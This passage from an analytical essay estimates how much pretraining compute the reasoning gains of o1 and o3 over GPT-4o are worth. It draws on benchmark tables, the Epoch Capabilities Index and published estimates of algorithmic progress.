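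A larger model also takes more compute to train, so it reduces total compute only after it has answered enough queries. Suppose GPT-4o has 250 billion active parameters, took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. A reasoning model that writes 15 times as much uses 7.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, and a larger model with 9 times the training compute uses 1.5 × 10¹⁵. Training the larger model takes an extra 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the savings per answer offset after about 33 billion answers. That would take less than four months at 300 million queries a day, which Villalobos and Atkinson use as an example of heavy use. With 85 times the training compute instead of 9, it would take more than six years.

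These figures assume that every question needs long thinking. A company can send easy questions to GPT-4o and only hard ones to the reasoning model, whereas the larger model costs three times as much as GPT-4o on every question. In the example with a multiplier of 9, splitting questions this way is cheaper on average than using the larger model if fewer than one question in seven needs the reasoning model. OpenAI would then never recover the cost of the larger training run.

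The exchange rate also depends on how the developer scales up training. If all the extra compute went into parameters, as in Snell and colleagues' comparison, the compute needed to generate each token would rise 9-fold instead of 3-fold. A developer can also train a smaller model on more text than would be optimal if only training compute mattered. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that using 16 times the training compute can reduce the compute needed to run a model of the same quality by a factor of five. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that such small models are also the best choice for a developer who plans to draw many samples per question.

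Long answers take slightly more compute than the calculation suggests because, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes, the compute per token is proportional to model size only when the text before it is short. Users also pay a price per token rather than the cost of the compute. On the Dutch mathematics exam, o1-preview used only 3.4 times as many tokens as GPT-4o, but at six times the price per token, those tokens would have cost about 20 times as much.

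### Scores at a fixed budget

Because o1's multiplier on the AIME ranged from 85 to 640 depending on its inference budget, a fair comparison must account for the budget. Evaluators can give every model the same budget or plot each model's score over a range of budgets. METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, usually fixes the budget. It considers one score sufficient for most purposes if scores level off at a fairly low budget, but less useful if they keep rising. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn that a low score on a tight budget may reflect the test's set-up instead of the model's ability.

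In *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Brown argues for plotting benchmark results against compute or cost, and praises ARC Prize for doing so. He says that a single score per benchmark made sense for GPT-2 and GPT-3, was already doubtful for GPT-4 and is now "kind of silly". He thinks developers still publish single scores because people expect them. The conversation also covers safety testing. A developer might test a model with $10 of inference per task and judge it safe, but a user could link many queries together and spend $1,000.

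A curve also needs a description of how the model used its token budget. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between lengthening the chain of thought, voting among finished answers, and searching over unfinished ones. A million tokens can have quite different effects in each case, so they want evaluators to report the whole procedure. The most useful result for estimating the jump from GPT-4o to o1 would be a curve for each model, measured with the same procedure and overlapping budgets, but OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

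### Charts with a logarithmic cost axis

Plotting scores against cost can mislead readers too. OpenAI's o1 plots and ARC Prize's o3 chart both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. In Forethought's essay on these charts, Ord points out that a straight line on such an axis looks like steady progress but means costs grow exponentially.

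By his reading of the o1 plot, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in thinking. If a score of 20% cost $1, then 50% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100. The two gains look the same on the chart, but the first would cost an extra $9 and the second an extra $90.

On ARC-AGI, Ord put the cost of o3's high setting at about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for about $3. With compute costs for a given result falling about fourfold a year, he calculated that closing this 1,000-fold gap would take five years. He therefore saw the result as a preview of what would be affordable around 2030 rather than the product of three months' progress since o1.

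Moving the curve to the left only makes the same results cheaper by a constant factor. Ord would be more impressed by a curve that rises more steeply or levels off at a higher score. He thinks the ARC-AGI curve moved left by a factor of about 3 from o1-preview to o1.

### The falling cost of a given score

Costs have fallen faster than Ord assumed. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 3 to 4.5 years.

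Epoch AI's main example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in those eight months, equivalent to a factor of about five per year. Epoch AI attributes the general trend to more concise reasoning, cheaper hardware, more efficient software and training small models on the answers of large ones.

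Other estimates vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. Giving more weight to the better-fitting trends raises this to 32,000, and leaving out one threshold, where o1's very high cost distorts the trend, brings it down to 27. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also report a very fast fall in cost on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on larger models' answers tend to do better on tests than in other work.

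The case for the larger non-reasoning model weakens as reasoning models use fewer tokens. If newer reasoning models can match o1 with a fifth of the tokens, they use 3 times as many tokens as GPT-4o instead of 15, and the break-even multiplier drops from 225 to 9. Cheaper hardware doesn't change that comparison, because it lowers the cost of running both models by the same factor.

A user's total bill can still rise. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from spending more because models are now used for larger tasks. Only the first inflates a multiplier on a fixed test such as GPQA.

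## How the multiplier changes from benchmark to benchmark

Most of the multipliers so far come from tests of mathematics, science and programming. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 was much smaller on other kinds of tests, and on a few benchmarks reasoning models hardly improved.

### Tests with small gains

Epoch AI used its benchmarking hub, a collection of test scores, to see how widely reasoning helps. It found pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models evaluated on the same test and compared the two groups' average scores. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the tests, and scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the rest.

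The survey shows how many tests improved, but not how much pretraining compute each gain is equivalent to, which also depends on the test's slope. The tests aren't a random sample either, because Epoch AI tends to collect benchmarks that matter for AI progress or the economy.

Two of the smallest improvements were on GeoBench, in which a model guesses the latitude and longitude where a photo was taken, and Lech Mazur's Writing, which tests how well it writes coherent and engaging fiction. The multiplier is 1 when there is no improvement, and Epoch AI notes that it would be below 1 on any test where the reasoning model did worse.

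OpenAI showed its trainers anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview to difficult open-ended prompts and asked which they preferred. The trainers favoured o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not on some language tasks.

Gains were uneven even on tests that a program can grade. The table shows pass@1 scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain, points | Gain, log-odds |
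|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 | 2.49 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 2.17 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 1.00 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 63.8% | 73.9% | 10.1 | 0.47 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 9.1 | 0.47 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 0.34 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 0.30 |

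On MMLU, o1 scored below o1-preview, which got 92.3%. On MathVista, the gain in log-odds was a fifth of the gain on MATH, although both benchmarks test mathematics.

The GPQA multiplier of 9 also hides large differences between subjects. If each subject had the slope used to calculate that figure, about 1.31 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, o1's multiplier would be about 45 in physics, 6 in chemistry and 2 in biology. The biology figure is very uncertain. The subject and overall scores imply that only about 19 of the 198 questions are biology, so the 7.6-point gain there is one or two questions. Physics and chemistry each have around 90 questions, so the difference between them is more reliable.

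### Factual recall

Factual recall contrasts usefully with mathematics. The earlier comparison on SimpleQA used the share of false answers, but OpenAI also reported the share of correct ones. The last column shows the remaining share, presumably questions the model declined to answer.

| Model | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
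| o3-mini | 15% | 80.3% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.5 answered far more SimpleQA questions correctly than o1. If GPT-4.5 used r times GPT-4o's pretraining compute, that much compute was more than enough to match o1, so o1's multiplier on SimpleQA is below r. On GPQA and the AIME, GPT-4.5 scored below o1, so the multiplier is above r. The size of the jump therefore depends on the benchmark, whatever GPT-4.5's compute was.

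Under this argument, all of GPT-4.5's improvement comes from compute, although OpenAI also changed its methods. But in log-odds, o1's gain on SimpleQA was only 36% of GPT-4.5's, so the new methods would have to account for nearly two thirds of GPT-4.5's gain before the multiplier could reach r.

o1's multiplier on SimpleQA, calculated with the same formula, is 2.3 if r is 10 and 1.8 if r is 5. The false-answer rate gave a multiplier of about 5 at r = 10. The two multipliers at r = 10 differ because o1 gave neither a correct nor a false answer to 9% of the questions, which lowers its false-answer rate without adding correct answers.

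PersonQA shows the same effect. o1's accuracy there gave a multiplier of 3.3 at r = 10. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* also lists false-answer rates of 52% for GPT-4o, 20% for o1 and 19% for GPT-4.5, which give o1 a multiplier of about 9. Accuracy is the better measure of what a model knows, because the false-answer rate also depends on how readily the model declines to answer.

o3-mini's 15% would give it a multiplier of about 0.05 at r = 10, meaning that GPT-4o could have matched it with a twentieth of its pretraining compute. That figure mostly reflects o3-mini's size.

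### Why some tests gain more than others

The most obvious explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Judging whether a story is engaging is much harder than marking an AIME answer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably broadly right, but it doesn't fit well with the results on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. o1 and o3-mini outperformed GPT-4.5 there, even though GPT-4.5 is known for good writing.

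Images may be another obstacle. GeoBench depends on them, and o1's small gain on MathVista suggests that difficulty reading diagrams can limit a model that is good at mathematics. But reasoning models did notably better on the Visual Physics Comprehension Test (VPCT), which also uses images.

Developers also put more effort into mathematics and programming than into guessing where a photo came from. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, expects that Llama 2 would easily beat the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody thinks that skill is worth measuring. Measured progress is therefore largely progress on tasks that developers chose to train for and evaluators chose to test. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of checkable answers, because developers can most easily train on tasks they can check.

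Factual recall probably depends more on pretraining. o1 still gained nearly 9 points on SimpleQA, so a chain of thought may help a model retrieve facts or rule out wrong answers.

Because of these differences, OpenAI's headline tests give a high estimate of the jump. The announcement of o1 opens with Codeforces, the AIME and GPQA, and OpenAI says it selected exams and benchmarks to highlight the improvement in reasoning, so they are unlikely to be representative. Ho and Berg's three tests have a similar bias, since two are in mathematics and the third, GPQA, includes a lot of physics.

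The multiplier varies even among these tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, had a multiplier four times as high on the Mock AIME as on GPQA. Its multipliers were higher on MATH than on the Mock AIME, whereas those of OpenAI's models were higher on the Mock AIME, so the tests rank differently for the two developers.

### A composite of many benchmarks

Averaging over many tests avoids having to choose one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the equation

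score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is the sigmoid, C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models share some of the tests, the fit can compare models that never took the same one.

Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 128.8, GPT-4.5 scores 137.6, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1. The jump from GPT-4o is 13.9 points to o1 and 18.3 points to o3.

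Converting points to compute requires a slope. Ho and colleagues estimated one from three generations of Meta's Llama models, using

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the data and methods. Within each generation, the models shared a training recipe, so b should be constant. The average value of k was 0.168.

The paper uses different units from the ECI. It puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gap of 0.84 units that corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit is about 23.8 points. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.387 units, or about 9.2 points. o1's gain of 13.9 points is then equivalent to multiplying GPT-4o's pretraining compute by 10^(13.9/9.2) ≈ 32, and o3's gain to multiplying it by about 96.

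The table repeats the conversion with other slopes. None of these multipliers is a published estimate.

| Basis for the slope | ECI points per tenfold increase in compute | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 130 | 600 |
| GPT-4.5, if r = 10 | 8.8 | 37 | 120 |
| Average of the Llama generations | 9.2 | 32 | 96 |
| First Llama generation | 9.9 | 25 | 71 |
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 18 | 46 |
| GPT-4.5, if r = 5 | 12.6 | 13 | 28 |

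The average Llama slope implies that GPT-4.5 used about 9 times GPT-4o's compute, close to the central guess of 10 based on OpenAI's hardware. This is some evidence that the slope is roughly right, although GPT-4.5's better methods must explain part of its score.

Unlike Epoch AI's GPT curve, the Llama slopes don't count gains from several years of better methods as gains from compute. This may be one reason the composite gives o1 a multiplier above 9, even though it includes tests on which reasoning helped little.

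However, the slope may be flatter for models as strong as GPT-4o. In the current ECI table, Llama 3.1 405B leads the 70B version by only 3.5 points. Assuming that Meta trained both on the same amount of text, the larger model used 5.8 times the compute, so the slope is 4.6 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, o1's multiplier would be about 1,000. In the same table, the slope between the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, which are much weaker, is about 15 points per tenfold increase. That would make o1's multiplier 8. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

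The scores are uncertain too. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4o is 124.2 to 130.7. With the average slope and o1's score held fixed, o1's multiplier ranges from 20 to 100 across that interval. The choice of baseline matters even more for o3. GPT-4.1 scores 137.5, and using it as the baseline instead of GPT-4o cuts o3's multiplier from 96 to 11.

A composite also depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues say their tests probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which would favour o1. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without any change in the models. An index with more tests of factual recall, writing and photo location would give o1 a lower multiplier, but there is no natural set of weights.

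The multiplier of 32 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much o1 improved on GPT-4o across the benchmarks researchers commonly run. It doesn't mean that o1 was as good as a 32-times-larger GPT-4o at any particular task. Such a model would probably know more facts than o1 and be worse at the AIME.

### One step or a yearly rate

Forecasters use multipliers like these to estimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given level of ability. Their estimates depend heavily on whether they treat reasoning training as a one-time gain or as part of a yearly rate.

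Suppose reasoning training gave a single tenfold gain, while all other improvements give a factor of 3 every year. The average annual gain then depends on the length of the period measured. Over a two-year period that includes o1, the total gain is 3² × 10 = 90, or a factor of 9.5 a year. Over five years, it is 3⁵ × 10 = 2,430, or 4.8 a year. Over only the seven months between GPT-4o and the full o1, the rate is about 155 a year.

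The difference matters for extrapolation. A forecaster who expects growth of 9.5 times a year to continue for two more years predicts another 90-fold increase, which assumes a second innovation as large as reasoning. A forecaster who treats reasoning as a one-time step predicts a 9-fold increase.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models separately from its yearly estimates, which mostly cover pretraining. Its best guess for all training, including post-training, is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Multiplying that rate by another 10 would count the gain from reasoning twice.

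Progress since o1 gives some support to treating the gain from reasoning as a yearly rate rather than a single step. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If reasoning had been a single step, the score should have jumped in late 2024 and then returned to its earlier pace. At 9.2 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra 8 points a year are equivalent to multiplying compute by about 7 each year.

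That factor reflects more than progress in reasoning methods. Developers put less effort into non-reasoning models once reasoning models were ahead, and they rapidly increased the compute they used for reasoning training, as in the tenfold increase from o1 to o3. Much of the continuing rise may therefore come from scaling up one innovation instead of finding new ones.

The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the pace rose in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration in the same month, but their method also detected one in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none.

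A few innovations have produced what looked like a steady yearly rate of progress before. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a factor of less than 10.

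Most of the remaining gain came from innovations that help more at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 in total. The Transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training text a further factor of 3.7. The advantage of these two changes grew as developers trained larger models, and that growth looked like a stream of new discoveries.

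They therefore treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute instead of a fixed number. If the gain from reasoning training also depends on compute, o1's multiplier applies only to models of about GPT-4o's scale. The multiplier could be close to 1 for a model as small as GPT-2 and much larger than 10 for one bigger than GPT-4o. Their experiments covered only pretraining, so they don't show whether the gain from reasoning training varies this way.

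They also found that the improvements they tested gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate effects. A forecaster who multiplies the gain from reasoning by every other published gain may therefore overstate the total.

### Whether to subtract the extra inference

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher yearly estimate. For each of several ability levels, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level and measures how quickly this minimum fell from 2023 to 2025. The weighted average of the trends is a nearly 60-fold drop per year, and the median is 16-fold. The overall guess for the next year is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

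The difference between the average and the median indicates how noisy the method is. Epoch AI notes that one of the trends implies a factor of 30,000 a year. A critic suspected that two models with unusually high training compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Removing both lowered the weighted average only to 44 and left the median at 16, so these models don't explain most of the result.

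A more basic objection is that MIRI measures catch-up, or how little compute a developer needs to repeat what someone else has already done. A later model can learn from a stronger model's answers, so repeating a result takes less compute than achieving it first. The compute-equivalent gain for o1 concerns scores that no GPT model had reached before, so MIRI's rate can't be used to check it.

MIRI's estimate also uses reasoning models at their highest effort and doesn't count their extra inference compute. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model, outscored the older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. They came out seven and a half months apart, which implies that training efficiency improved by a factor of about 40 a year. But the newer model is more expensive to run, because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens.

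Subtracting the gain from longer thinking makes a large difference for o1. If training and thinking contributed equally to a tenfold gain, training alone contributed a factor of about 3.2, and the rate in the two-year example above falls from 9.5 a year to about 5.3. With Ord's split for mathematics, almost none of the step would remain.

Which version to use depends on the forecast. Someone estimating how large a training run a developer needs to reach some ability should keep the full gain, because the extra inference happens after the training run. Someone estimating the cost of doing a given amount of work should subtract the extra inference or count its cost separately. *The Price of Progress* counts it by measuring what it costs to run a model at a given score, and finds that this cost falls by a factor of about 3 a year for open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

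Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, would leave reasoning out of efficiency estimates because he considers it, like image handling and tool use, an important change that is "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer and a better balance of model size and training text, have raised efficiency only about 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data separately. He also says that he wrote the post quickly and isn't an expert.

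A commenter replied that reasoning training can be quantified, because a smaller model with it can match a larger one without it. They also argued that reasoning training made possible some advanced mathematics and programming that were far out of reach for older models.

Both positions fit some of the evidence on o1. GPT-4.5, which had a larger pretraining run, surpasses o1 on SimpleQA, so the multiplier describes a feasible alternative there. Matching o1 on GPQA would have taken a run only moderately larger than GPT-4.5's. For o3 on SWE-bench Verified, the formula gives a run that no one could carry out, so Byrnes's description is more accurate than any multiplier.

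The distinction also affects how Byrnes reads Amodei's guess that better methods make training about 4 times as efficient each year. Amodei discussed reasoning separately, as a change of paradigm, so his figure seems to exclude it. Epoch AI's figure of 10 times a year includes post-training. The two figures therefore disagree less than they appear to, and some of the gap may be the gain from reasoning.
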